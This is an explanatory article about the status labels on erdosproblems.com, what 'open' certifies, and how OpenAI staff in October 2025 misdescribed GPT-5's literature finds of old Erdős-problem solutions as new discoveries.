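# What "open" means on erdosproblems.com, and how the label was misread in 2025

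## How erdosproblems.com lists problems and gives each a status

erdosproblems.com is an online catalogue of mathematical problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs it. Each problem has its own page, and at the top of the page stands a status: open, proved, disproved, solved, or one of a few rarer labels. In October 2025 staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The solutions turned out to be old ones: as Scientific American reported, two mathematicians had used ChatGPT to search for lost answers in the published literature. The problems had carried the status "open", by which Bloom means only that he knows of no solution, and the announcement rested on a stronger reading of the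 word.

### Erdős's problems and Bloom's list

Erdős worked in number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections) and several neighbouring fields. He travelled for years at a time and posed problems as he went. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put them in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, and he often promised the first solver a prize, from $10 to thousands of dollars. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, and the same problem can appear in several of them in different forms. The solutions are just as scattered. Sawhney and Sellke (2025) point out in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that this makes it very hard to tell an open problem from one that was solved decades ago but that most mathematicians have forgotten.

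Partial lists of Erdős's problems already existed. He wrote some himself, including *On the combinatorial problems which I would most like to see solved*, which he submitted in 1979. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* collects 170 problems about graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines.

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he began a private list in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put a couple of hundred of them on a website, with code that ChatGPT wrote, and thought perhaps nobody else would use it. He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the more obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Sawhney and Sellke date the site to early 2024, but Bloom's own account is the better authority and fits the other evidence. By April 2024, escabeche (2024) had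 already counted 589 problems, 159 of them solved, in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, a post on the community weblog MetaFilter.

Bloom chooses the problems, and he calls his selection personal and subjective. In the site's FAQ, he says he wants all the *interesting* Erdős problems, not every question Erdős wrote down. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it in a published standalone list or offered money for it. Otherwise it should usually make sense by itself, which rules out a remark like "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma. Bloom also includes problems that other people posed and Erdős liked and repeated, such as Stanisław Ulam's question of whether the plane contains a dense set of points whose pairwise distances are all rational. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a paper Bloom co-wrote about an AI benchmark, names six more that did not originate with Erdős.

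Bloom also rewords many of the problems when he finds the original wordy or hard to follow. Sometimes he has to decide what Erdős meant. Problem #872 concerns a game in which two players take turns choosing numbers, one trying to prolong the game and the other to end it. Erdős never specified who moves first, and the answer may depend on it. A status therefore applies to a particular wording of a problem, which can differ from the wording in Erdős's paper.

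### What a problem page holds

Problem #143, as it stood in December 2025, is a good specimen. The status line reads "OPEN", followed by a sentence saying that no finite computation can resolve the problem, and then by the prize, $500. (Where Erdős named different sums at different times, Bloom shows the highest. He does not pay the prizes himself; a foundation does, after a reputable journal has published the solution.)

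Below that comes the statement. Take an infinite set of real numbers greater than 1, such that no whole-number multiple of one member comes closer than 1 to any other member. Must the set be sparse? The page gives two precise versions of the question:

- Does the sum of 1/(x log x), over all members x, stay finite?
- Does the sum of 1/x, over the members below n, grow more slowly than log n?

Bloom's remarks follow, with references to the literature. When the members are whole numbers, the condition implies that no member divides another. Mathematicians call such a set primitive, and Erdős proved in 1935 that the first sum is finite for every primitive set. Bloom credits Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman with a 2025 proof that the answer to the second question is yes for real numbers in general. The first question is still unanswered, so the problem is still listed as "open", and the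 label doesn't show that the second question has been settled.

The remarks can also contain mistakes. In December 2025 the page for #858, a problem about how large a certain weighted sum can be, credited two papers from the 1960s with proving that this maximum tends to zero. By April 2026 Bloom had edited the page to say that their result applies only to infinite sets. The page also recorded a new solution, by Przemek Chojecki and the AI model GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the maximum tends to about 0.618.

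Many pages end with the date of the last edit. Bloom added this feature in September 2025 after Seewoo Lee complained that the statement of problem #975 had changed while he was translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs (Lee 2025, chat thread *Tracking update of Erdos problem website (and Erdos 975)*). The date covers edits to both the statement and the remarks, so a new date doesn't necessarily mean that the problem has changed.

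A block of further data follows. One line shows whether the problem's *statement*, as distinct from a proof, has been written in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the Google DeepMind project that supplied the Lean version of #143, a collection of both unsolved conjectures and solved problems. Readers can also mark that they like a problem, find it difficult or tractable, are working on it, or want collaborators. On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1103*, a user named Woett had by December 2025 marked that he liked the problem, was working on it, and wanted collaborators.

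Each page also has a comment thread. Bloom added the threads in August 2025 at the suggestion of colleagues, and the site, until then a reference list, became a place to discuss the problems. Quanta Magazine describes how Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted progress on problem #1102 that November. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, replied that he had found a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn persuaded him that the argument was sound. The threads also matter for the statuses, because Bloom asks readers to report solutions he has missed either in a comment or by email.

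### What each status means

An early version of the site had only two labels, open and solved. By December 2025 Bloom used a finer set.

**Proved** means the answer is yes, or the conjecture is true. Problem #164 is whether the sum of 1/(n log n), which also appears in #143, is larger for the prime numbers than for any other primitive set. Jared Lichtman proved that it is. **Disproved** means the answer is no. Either label can include "Lean" when a computer has checked the argument.

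**Solved** covers problems that have been settled other than by proof or disproof, typically because they weren't yes-or-no questions. Problem #882 is to determine how large a set of whole numbers up to n can be if no sum formed from its members divides another such sum. The maximum size is known to lie between log₂ n − 1 and log₂ n + ½ log₂ log n plus a constant. The two bounds have the same main term but leave a small gap, and according to the problem's page, the upper bound can probably be lowered. Bloom counts the problem as solved, though a stricter editor might not.

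**Open**, in the narrow sense, applies to problems like #143 that no finite computation could settle, since they concern infinite sets or behaviour in the limit. Two other labels cover unsolved problems that a computer might settle by finding a single example. A problem is **falsifiable** if one finite counterexample would disprove it, and **verifiable** if one finite example would prove it. For instance, a conjecture that every whole number has some checkable property is falsifiable.

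A **decidable** problem is one that mathematicians have reduced to a finite check that nobody has finished. Problem #580 concerns graphs with n points in which at least half the points are each linked to at least n/2 others. The question is whether every such graph must contain every tree (a connected graph without loops) on at most n/2 points. According to the site's entry, as reproduced on primereboot.pages.dev, Zhao proved this for all sufficiently large n. That leaves finitely many values of n, each with finitely many graphs, so in principle a computer could check them all.

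Checking every case directly is impractical, because there are 2^153 ways to draw links among just 18 labelled points. The 2026 preprint *Certified SAT Verification of the Vertex Formulation of Erdős Problem #580* extends the check to n = 19. For n = 18, the one hard case, it needed existing theorems to rule out 42 of the 47 possible trees before a computer checked the other five. The problem's wording also matters. The site's version covers trees with at most n/2 *points*, while the classical conjecture allows n/2 *links*, which means one more point. Finishing the check for the site's version would therefore leave the classical conjecture unsettled.

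A problem is **independent** if the standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, can neither prove nor disprove it. The labels **not provable** and **not disprovable** mean that mathematicians have shown the corresponding half of this.

### Who sets the status

Bloom no longer writes the labels alone. He, Tao and other contributors maintain a public file on the code-sharing site GitHub that lists a status for every problem. This community database grew out of a project to link the problems to an encyclopedia of integer sequences, which Tao (2025) announced on 1 September 2025. On 26 September, Tao mentioned in Lee's thread that the database already stored the date each problem's status last changed. The database therefore cannot have been a response to the October dispute.

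The site also colours each problem red (open) or green (solved). In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (February 2026), Franz Huschenbeth asked which of the database's statuses count as open. He worked out that open, falsifiable and verifiable problems were red and the rest green. He then noticed that #580 was red even though its status was decidable, and guessed that the remaining computation was too large for anyone to call the problem solved.

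Bloom replied in the thread on 6 February that the status text now comes straight from the database, so that others can update it, while he sets the colour by hand. The two usually agree because he or somebody else changes both at about the same time. He described the status as a summary, "sometimes somewhat arbitrary", of the remarks on the page. For many problems, he said, it is a matter of taste when they count as solved. He gave the example of a statement that has been proved for all large numbers, with a finite computation left over, which is the situation of #580.

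The status of a problem with several parts can also depend on the same kind of judgement. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that an AI agent settled two of the three parts of problem #12, which the site still lists as open. In problem #741, "density" has more than one technical meaning. The agent settled the question for two of the meanings and a third is still unresolved, but the site marks the problem as solved. Both decisions are defensible, but nobody could have predicted them from the definitions of the labels.

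### How many problems are open

Any count of problems by status depends on the date and on which labels are added together. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems took a snapshot of the database on 17 October 2026, when it held 1,221 problems. The table uses the colours that Huschenbeth described in February.

| Status | Problems | Willems's grouping | Colour on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 336 | resolved | green |
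| Disproved | 139 | resolved | green |
| Solved | 101 | resolved | green |
| Open | 593 | unresolved | red |
| Falsifiable | 25 | unresolved | red |
| Verifiable | 7 | unresolved | red |
| Decidable | 8 | unresolved | green as a rule, but red for #580 |
| Not disprovable | 6 | unresolved | green |
| Not provable | 3 | unresolved | green |
| Independent | 3 | unresolved | green |

Under Willems's grouping, 576 problems are resolved and 645 are not. Counting only the problems labelled "open" gives 593. Adding the falsifiable and verifiable problems gives 625, and adding the decidable ones gives 633. The remaining twelve of the 645 are the most debatable, because a proof that the axioms cannot settle a question arguably resolves it.

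A problem's status in the database can also be out of date. In the same snapshot, five problems had a recorded Lean solution but were still listed as unresolved, because a Lean solution can enter the database before a person has reviewed it.

Bloom keeps adding problems, so the number of open problems can rise even as more are settled. In April 2024 the site had 159 settled problems and 430 without a solution on record. By 31 October 2025, according to Sawhney and Sellke, it had 420 settled problems and 685 open ones, out of 1,105. A problem's label may also change well after the problem is solved. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

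## What "open" certifies, and why solved problems can carry the label

On 17 October 2025, during the dispute over OpenAI's announcement, Bloom explained that he calls a problem "open" when he personally is unaware of a paper that solves it. The label doesn't indicate how hard he has looked, and a problem can carry it even if its solution has been published in a journal he has never read.

The site contains similar warnings. A disclaimer on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #14*, as it stood on 6 December 2025, says that the status reflects his current belief and that there may be literature he doesn't know about. In the FAQ, Bloom answers the question of whether the database is up to date with "No, but that is the eventual goal." He tells readers not to assume that an "unsolved" problem is in fact unsolved, and to search the literature themselves before putting much effort into a solution.

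It isn't clear whether readers could have seen the FAQ's warning before October 2025. The wording appears in a copy from 26 February 2026, which is too late to tell. The same answer mentions the comment threads, so Bloom must have written or revised it after he added them in August 2025. The warning itself could be older, or he could have added it because of the dispute.

### Three ways to read the label

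Mathematicians ordinarily call a problem open when nobody has solved it. In this sense, any correct proof is a discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom rely on this sense in *FrontierMath Erdős* when they argue that an AI model can't reproduce the answer to an open problem from the literature, because the literature has no complete solution. They have better grounds for this than the label alone, since Bloom picked the benchmark's 68 problems himself and mathematicians have given most of them a great deal of attention in recent decades.

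Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that, in practice, "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A reader who accepts this can conclude that a published solution, if there is one, is probably not easy to find. But the reader can't tell from the label how good the search was, and so can't tell whether a new proof is likely to be the first.

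Bloom's definition is weaker still, because it doesn't imply that anyone has searched. A reader can conclude only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so the sensible next step is to look for one. The AI contributions wiki, a public page that Tao started to record what AI tools have done on Erdős problems, similarly describes the open status as "provisional" where no thorough literature review exists.

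The evidence favours Bloom's version over Sawhney and Sellke's, at least for some problems. Problem #705, for example, concerns networks made by taking finitely many points in the plane and linking every pair exactly one unit apart. If such a network has no short loops, are three colours always enough to colour the points so that no two linked points match? Paul O'Donnell showed that the answer is no, in a 1999 thesis and then in two papers from 2000 called "Arbitrary Girth, 4-Chromatic Unit Distance Graphs in the Plane". A specialist could tell from that title that the networks can avoid loops up to any chosen length and still need four colours. Yet *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site still listed #705 as open in December 2025. It is hard to believe that a professional had searched seriously for an existing solution.

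### Why "open" is harder to support than "proved"

One paper is enough to justify the label "proved" if somebody has checked the argument and confirmed that it answers the question on the page. People make mistakes about this, but anyone who doubts the label can read the paper.

Nothing comparable can show that a problem is "open" in the strong sense, meaning that nobody has solved it. Someone would have to go through every journal, thesis, preprint and blog post in every language, and would still miss proofs that people never wrote down. A search that finds nothing only makes an existing solution less likely.

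How much a failed search lowers the chance that a solution exists in the literature depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance starts at 5% and that a search would find an existing solution half the time. After one failed search, the chance is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. A second failed search of the same quality would lower it to 1.3%, but only if the two searches were independent, which they usually aren't. If one person misses a paper because of its unhelpful title, the next person is likely to miss it for the same reason.

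Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search by an AI model a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution. That seems about right, as long as readers remember that the search can miss a published solution.

### Where solutions hide

As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on #490 and mentioned it to other students at an informal meeting as a beautiful problem. He eventually found a 1976 paper that had already solved it. The paper was titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which doesn't identify the problem, since Erdős posed thousands. Searching for "#490" would not have found the paper, because papers older than Bloom's site don't use his numbers.

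Problem #1089 has a better-hidden solution. The problem concerns g, the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. For n = 2, g is d + 2, because at most d + 1 points can all be the same distance from one another (three in the plane, four in ordinary space). Erdős asked how g grows, and in particular whether g/d^(n−1) approaches a limit as d increases. It does, and for n ≥ 2 the limit is 1/(n−1)!.

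Bannai and Bannai had settled this in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. Other mathematicians call a set of points with at most s different distances an s-distance set, and ask how large one can be. The two questions are equivalent, since g is one more than the size of the largest set with at most n − 1 distances. But someone who searches for Erdős's wording is unlikely to come across the other term.

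The solutions to two of the problems GPT-5 matched with old papers in October 2025 were hard to find for similar reasons. The 1984 paper that answers #515 proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The answer to #1043 is in a side comment between two theorems, and the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, overlooked it.

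Some answers aren't in research papers. Feng and colleagues found that #397 was essentially a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Erdős could also lose track of his own results. He posed #333 after he and Donald Newman had published a theorem in 1977 that leads directly to the answer. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that an AI model had solved #333 and that, to the best of his knowledge, no human had done so before. Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed to the 1977 paper a few hours later.

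Feng and colleagues suggest that such solutions are often so simple that they would attract no attention if a human had produced them. This would explain why the people who knew the answers didn't announce them or tell Bloom.

Other problem lists have the same difficulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, removed a problem taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list in group theory, because the answer was already in the literature.

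### How often the label is out of date

Feng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. From 2 to 9 December 2025, their team, led by Google DeepMind, ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia is built on the Gemini Deep Think model and includes a component that checks proposed solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose. The run left 212 answers that might be correct.

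Mathematicians then went through the 212 answers. Most of them weren't specialists in the relevant areas, so they aimed to narrow the set quickly, at the risk of misjudging some answers, and passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of experts. In the final tally, the team marked 12 answers as ambiguous, 137 as fundamentally flawed and 63 as technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because Aletheia had misread a technical term or the site's wording was faulty, which left 13 that correctly answered the intended question.

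| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution | #652, #1051 |
| New solution to one part of the problem | #654, #1040 |
| Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found an earlier one | #397, #659, #935, #1089 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already had a solution | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

Four of the results were new and nine were old. Some accounts give five and eight, the split when the paper first appeared in January 2026, because the team then counted #935 as a new partial solution. Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on the page for a different problem, #367. The team checked Aletheia's logs, found no sign that it had read that page, and reclassified #935 as a rediscovery in the version of 5 February. The number of supposedly new solutions had once been as high as nine, and every reduction came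 from identifying what was already in the literature rather than from finding a mathematical error.

Nine out of 700 is 1.3%, and eight is 1.1%. Nine slightly overstates the number of wrong labels. Problem #935 has three parts, and van Doorn's construction settled only the second, so "open" still fairly described the whole problem. For #659, the earlier source is a 2014 blog post that omits one of the cases needed for a full proof. Excluding those two leaves seven, or 1%.

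*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cautions that 13 out of 700 in the same experiment is not a success rate for proving things. The 13 include answers retrieved from the literature, and nobody had independently established that the 700 problems were unsolved. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure AI ability, but it matters less here, because a study of how often the label is wrong should start from every problem that carries it. The figure of nine is the weak point, because it is almost certainly too low.

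Aletheia did not reliably detect old solutions. In four of the nine cases it produced an answer without identifying the earlier one, which people found only when they checked whether Aletheia's answer was new. No one did this check for the 488 problems for which Aletheia had no plausible answer. Some of those may also have earlier solutions that Aletheia did not find and the team had no reason to look for.

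Earlier searches had also removed some of the easier cases. The ten that GPT-5 found in October were off the list by December, and Bloom had changed other labels before that after learning of old solutions. Adding back only those ten gives 19 problems out of roughly 710, or a little under 3%.

The October search shows how much one pass can miss. Sawhney and Sellke asked GPT-5 to look for a published solution to every problem listed as open. Judging by the problem numbers, #333, #591, #705 and #992 were all on the site by then, but GPT-5 found none of their solutions. Two months later, Aletheia found all four.

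Even the four results classified as new may turn out to have been found before. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". They think it plausible that people found these solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they didn't seem important enough.

This evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for the true rate, but a rate above 1% is well supported, and 3% or more wouldn't be surprising. No single rate fits every problem on the list. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom describes many of the problems that AI has solved as obscure, forgotten until his site popularised them. Such a problem may be labelled open after very little searching. By contrast, mathematicians had written numerous papers on the unit distance problem, #90, before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, so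 it was never very likely that all of those specialists had missed a published solution.

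## How a literature search was announced as ten new solutions

One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing erdosproblems.com when he came to problem #339. He had seen similar conjectures before, and this one looked too straightforward to be still open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a paper that solved it. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, and "it just told me there was a reference", as he later said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

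Sawhney doubted the "open" label, so he looked for a solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI, and together they looked for solutions to the other problems on the list.

### The search and its results

Sawhney and Sellke describe their method in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, which OpenAI released on 20 November 2025. For every problem listed as open, they asked GPT-5 to find a published solution or, failing that, any partial progress worth mentioning on the site. They gave it a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet despite the "open" label. They gave no hints about particular problems.

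Sellke and Sawhney asked some of the questions in ChatGPT in the ordinary way. For the rest, they used OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools, which let them query many problems in parallel and have GPT-5 filter the answers. Sellke mentioned thousands of queries, or several for each of the roughly 700 open problems. Both think that anyone using ChatGPT could have got similar results on any one problem, and a few other users of erdosproblems.com were already trying.

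Telling the model to search despite the "open" label was probably wise. According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price later noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They were asking for new proofs rather than old papers, but a model could plausibly stop searching for the same reason.

The search turned up published solutions to ten problems: #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #883 (the second of its two parts), #903, #1043 and #1079. GPT-5 found partial progress in the literature on ten others: #32, #167, #188, #750, #788, #811, #827, #829, #1011 and #1017. The October posts listed eleven problems with partial progress because they included #1041, where, according to the November paper, the contribution was to correct a misprint in the statement.

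Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and easy to check by hand. They saw no case where GPT-5 falsely reported finding a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

### Three of the ten finds

Problem #339 concerns a set of whole numbers such that every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r of its members. The squares are an example, with r = 4. The question is whether the sums of exactly r *different* members must make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to N, for all large N.

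Erdős and Ronald Graham posed #339 in a 100-page paper from 1980 that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. A person could check all the citing papers, but few would do so for a problem of modest importance. Users of the site had discussed #339 without finding the solution. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query, from a screenshot. The hard part was sifting through the papers, where a machine that reads quickly has an advantage.

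Problem #515 was harder to match with its solution. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative everywhere. If f is entire and not a polynomial, is there a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every λ > 0? (Polynomials grow too slowly. For f(z) = z, the integral is infinite whenever λ is 1 or less.)

The 1984 paper that answers the question is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is *subharmonic*, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The function log|f| is well known to be subharmonic, and if F = λ log|f|, then e^(−F) is 1/|f|^λ. A specialist would see the connection at once, but a search for Erdős's integral would probably miss the paper.

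The theorem covers Erdős's problem only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows the value minus infinity, because log|f| falls to minus infinity wherever f is zero. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that clarify the definition. It later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

Problem #1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1, for a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1. In 1958, Erdős and his co-authors asked whether there is always a straight line on which the perpendicular projection of this region has length at most 2. If f(z) = z, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its projection has length exactly 2 on every line.

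Christian Pommerenke answered Erdős's question in a side comment in a 1961 paper, using a region whose projection is longer than 2.386 in every direction. His next theorem shows that some direction always gives a projection shorter than 3.30. The comment relies on a star-shaped figure from his 1959 paper, which is in German and contains most of the argument. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them. Besides finding the 1961 paper, somebody had to notice the comment, follow its citation and work out that the two papers together settle the problem.

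Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney later joined him there, so they had some reason to make the finds sound impressive. Still, anyone can look up the old papers, and they do seem to contain solutions that a keyword search would miss.

In one case, GPT-5 also supplied a small, easy step of the argument without being asked. Part of #750 is to find a graph that needs infinitely many colours, but in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper proves something slightly different: any m points include nearly m that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. GPT-5 deduced the result Erdős wanted from the fact that the larger group has at least half of those points.

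### The one new result

Sawhney and Sellke also report a solution to #848, which really was unsolved. The problem concerns sets of numbers up to N in which, for any members a and b (including a = b), ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. They make up 4% of all numbers, and Erdős asked whether any larger set is possible.

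Wouter van Doorn had already observed in the problem's comment thread that the case a = b limits the set to about 10.5% of the numbers. Sawhney wrote a prompt based on another comment, by Stijn Cambie, and GPT-5 Pro ran for 21 minutes and produced the idea of considering a single "unexpected" member b, one whose remainder on division by 25 is neither 7 nor 18. If a has remainder 7 or 18, then 25 can't divide ab + 1, so ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of some other prime, which happens for only about 37% of these values of a. One unexpected member therefore rules out most of the numbers that the largest possible set would contain, and the limit falls to about 5.5%.

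GPT-5 supplied the key idea, but people did the work before and after it. GPT-5 tried to finish the proof but made numerous errors, and Sawhney completed it. For example, if b is even, then ab + 1 is odd and 4 can't divide it, which lowers the limit to 3.8%, less than the 4% already achieved. So a largest possible set has no even unexpected members, and similar arguments deal with the other cases once N is large enough.

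Even a proof that GPT-5 writes out in full may not be new. In the same paper, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking the model a question about error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound. They added a matching construction and were excited to have settled the question. They then learned that Noga Alon, whom GPT-5 hadn't mentioned, had published the result almost three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound.

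### From "listed as open" to "unsolved"

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, announced the discovery about #339 on X on 11 October 2025 (already the 12th in Europe). A Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage preserves his words. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had just solved #339, which was listed as open, "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". He was joking on two meanings of "solved", and the end of the sentence makes clear that GPT-5 had found an old solution. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) makes the joke more obvious by putting the first "solved" in quotation marks, which Bubeck hadn't used.

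On 17 October, Sellke quoted Bubeck's post and added that he and Sawhney had "pushed further on this" and "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". This was accurate, but "found" is ambiguous, because mathematicians use it both for thinking of a proof and for coming across one in a journal. Sellke's readers could work out which he meant, since "this" referred to a literature search and "listed as" described the website. He also mentioned that Erdős's original paper on #827 contained an error, which later authors had explained and fixed. But a reader who saw only the sentence about the ten problems could easily have thought that Sellke and Sawhney had solved them themselves.

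Bubeck published a second post that day, which he has since deleted. A Hacker News commenter recalled that it opened by declaring that an AI-driven revolution in science had officially begun. The Decoder points out that Bubeck wrote "found solutions" although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. The phrase sounds much more like a claim of discovery with that opening and without the joke about #339.

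Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others. He added that all of them had been "open for decades".

Weil kept Sellke's verb, "found", but applied it to unsolved problems. An unsolved problem has no existing solution to locate, so "found" could now only mean that GPT-5 had created one. "Open for decades" couldn't describe the website either, because Bloom began his list in 2023. It was a claim about the history of mathematics, and it was wrong, because Pommerenke had settled #1043 three years after Erdős posed it.

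### Bloom's reply and the retractions

Bloom replied on X that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He wrote that GPT-5 had found references that solved the problems, and that "open" meant only that he hadn't known of those references. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* also quotes him as writing, "No need to describe it as something it's not!" The Decoder misquoted Bloom as saying "misinterpretation", a milder charge.

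OpenAI's competitors joined in the criticism. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist with his own petard", Shakespeare's phrase for a man blown up by his own bomb.

Weil posted a retraction less than three hours after Sellke's post, according to the times that X encodes in post ID numbers. He wrote that he had "actually misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough". He still thought the result was very cool, but said he had used the wrong words and would delete his own post because he could no longer edit it.

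Bubeck deleted his second post the next day and said that people had misunderstood him. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied in *Erdosgate* that he knew nobody who believed this. The following week Bubeck published a longer explanation, which Marcus quotes in part. The quoted parts contain no apology, but Bubeck acknowledged that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion" and wrote that he was excited about how AI can help researchers navigate existing knowledge. He added that his 11 October remark about #339 was "obviously meant as tongue-in-cheek", though he now saw that the moment called for a more serious tone. That remark was obviously tongue-in-cheek, as he said, but the post he had deleted was a different one.

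OpenAI was more careful afterwards. The November paper puts the ten finds in a chapter called "Deep literature search" and #848 in a separate chapter of new results. OpenAI also distinguished literature review from new proofs when it announced the paper. Weil later told an interviewer that saving people from struggling with an already solved problem is "an acceleration all of its own", according to The Decoder. OpenAI's model made a real discovery in May 2026, when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but Bubeck said that it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", as quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

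### How much of the error came from the label

Some people on Hacker News thought the criticism was unfair. One commenter, gpjt, blamed the way X displays quoted posts. Weil had quoted Sellke, who had quoted Bubeck, but X shows only one level of quotation. Weil would have had Bubeck's remark about literature search in mind, and his readers wouldn't have seen it.

This is a reasonable defence of Sellke, whose post was correct and quoted Bubeck's directly. It doesn't work for Weil, because "previously unsolved" was false in any context. Another commenter, moefh, also pointed out that Weil himself said he had misunderstood Sellke, so readers weren't just missing context that Weil had.

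The defenders had a stronger case when they said that the search was valuable, and some critics went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But the false claim of originality came from Weil. GPT-5 had supplied references to other people's papers, and Bubeck's first post credited an earlier solution.

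Another commenter, strangescript, thought Bloom's site deserved some of the blame, since a list of open problems is of little use if a search can solve them. The three examples above suggest that the searches weren't trivial, but the complaint has some merit. Bloom's sense of "open" is much weaker than the usual one, and the site may not have warned readers of this at the time. If the label had been "no solution known to this site", Sellke would probably have used similar wording, and Weil would have been much less likely to change it to "unsolved".

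Even so, most of the responsibility is Weil's. Sawhney, Sellke and Bubeck had all seen the same label and understood that a problem marked "open" could already have a published solution. Weil had their explanation in front of him. His claim was extraordinary enough to need checking, and he could have asked Sellke, who worked at the same company, what "found" meant before posting.

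## What the site and its users changed, and whether it worked

By early December 2025, the other problems listed as open had the same disclaimer as #14. In it, Bloom warns that there may be papers he doesn't know about. He asks readers to search the literature before they put significant effort into a problem, and to add anything relevant they find in a comment.

A copy of the site from April 2024 has no disclaimer. The disclaimer's request for comments dates from August 2025 or later, because the site had no comment threads before then. It isn't clear whether Bloom wrote that request before or after the October dispute, or whether the dispute influenced it. A disclaimer might not have helped Weil, because by his own account he had misread Sellke's post, not a problem page.

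The disclaimer is worded the same under every problem, so readers can't use it to judge how likely it is that a solution has been overlooked. Problem #30 is about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Erdős and Turán proved in 1941 that a Sidon set among the numbers up to N can have at most about √N + N^(1/4) members, and Erdős offered $1,000 to anyone who could settle whether the true maximum stays much closer to √N. Bloom's remarks follow the work on this bound up to a 2025 paper that multiplies the N^(1/4) by 0.98183. Problem #42 is also about Sidon sets, but in December 2025 its page had no remarks or references. An overlooked solution would be astonishing for #30 but only mildly surprising for #42, so the remarks are a better guide than the disclaimer to how much to trust the label.

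### Recording searches and AI results

Failed literature searches normally go unrecorded, so the next person has to repeat them. Some users now post theirs, as in the threads for #689 and #990, where they reported that an AI model had searched for a published solution and found none. This is weak evidence that no solution is in print, but it's more than the label provides. These posts are most useful when they name the model and the date of the search, because a newer tool may find what an older one missed, as Aletheia did with four problems two months after the GPT-5 search.

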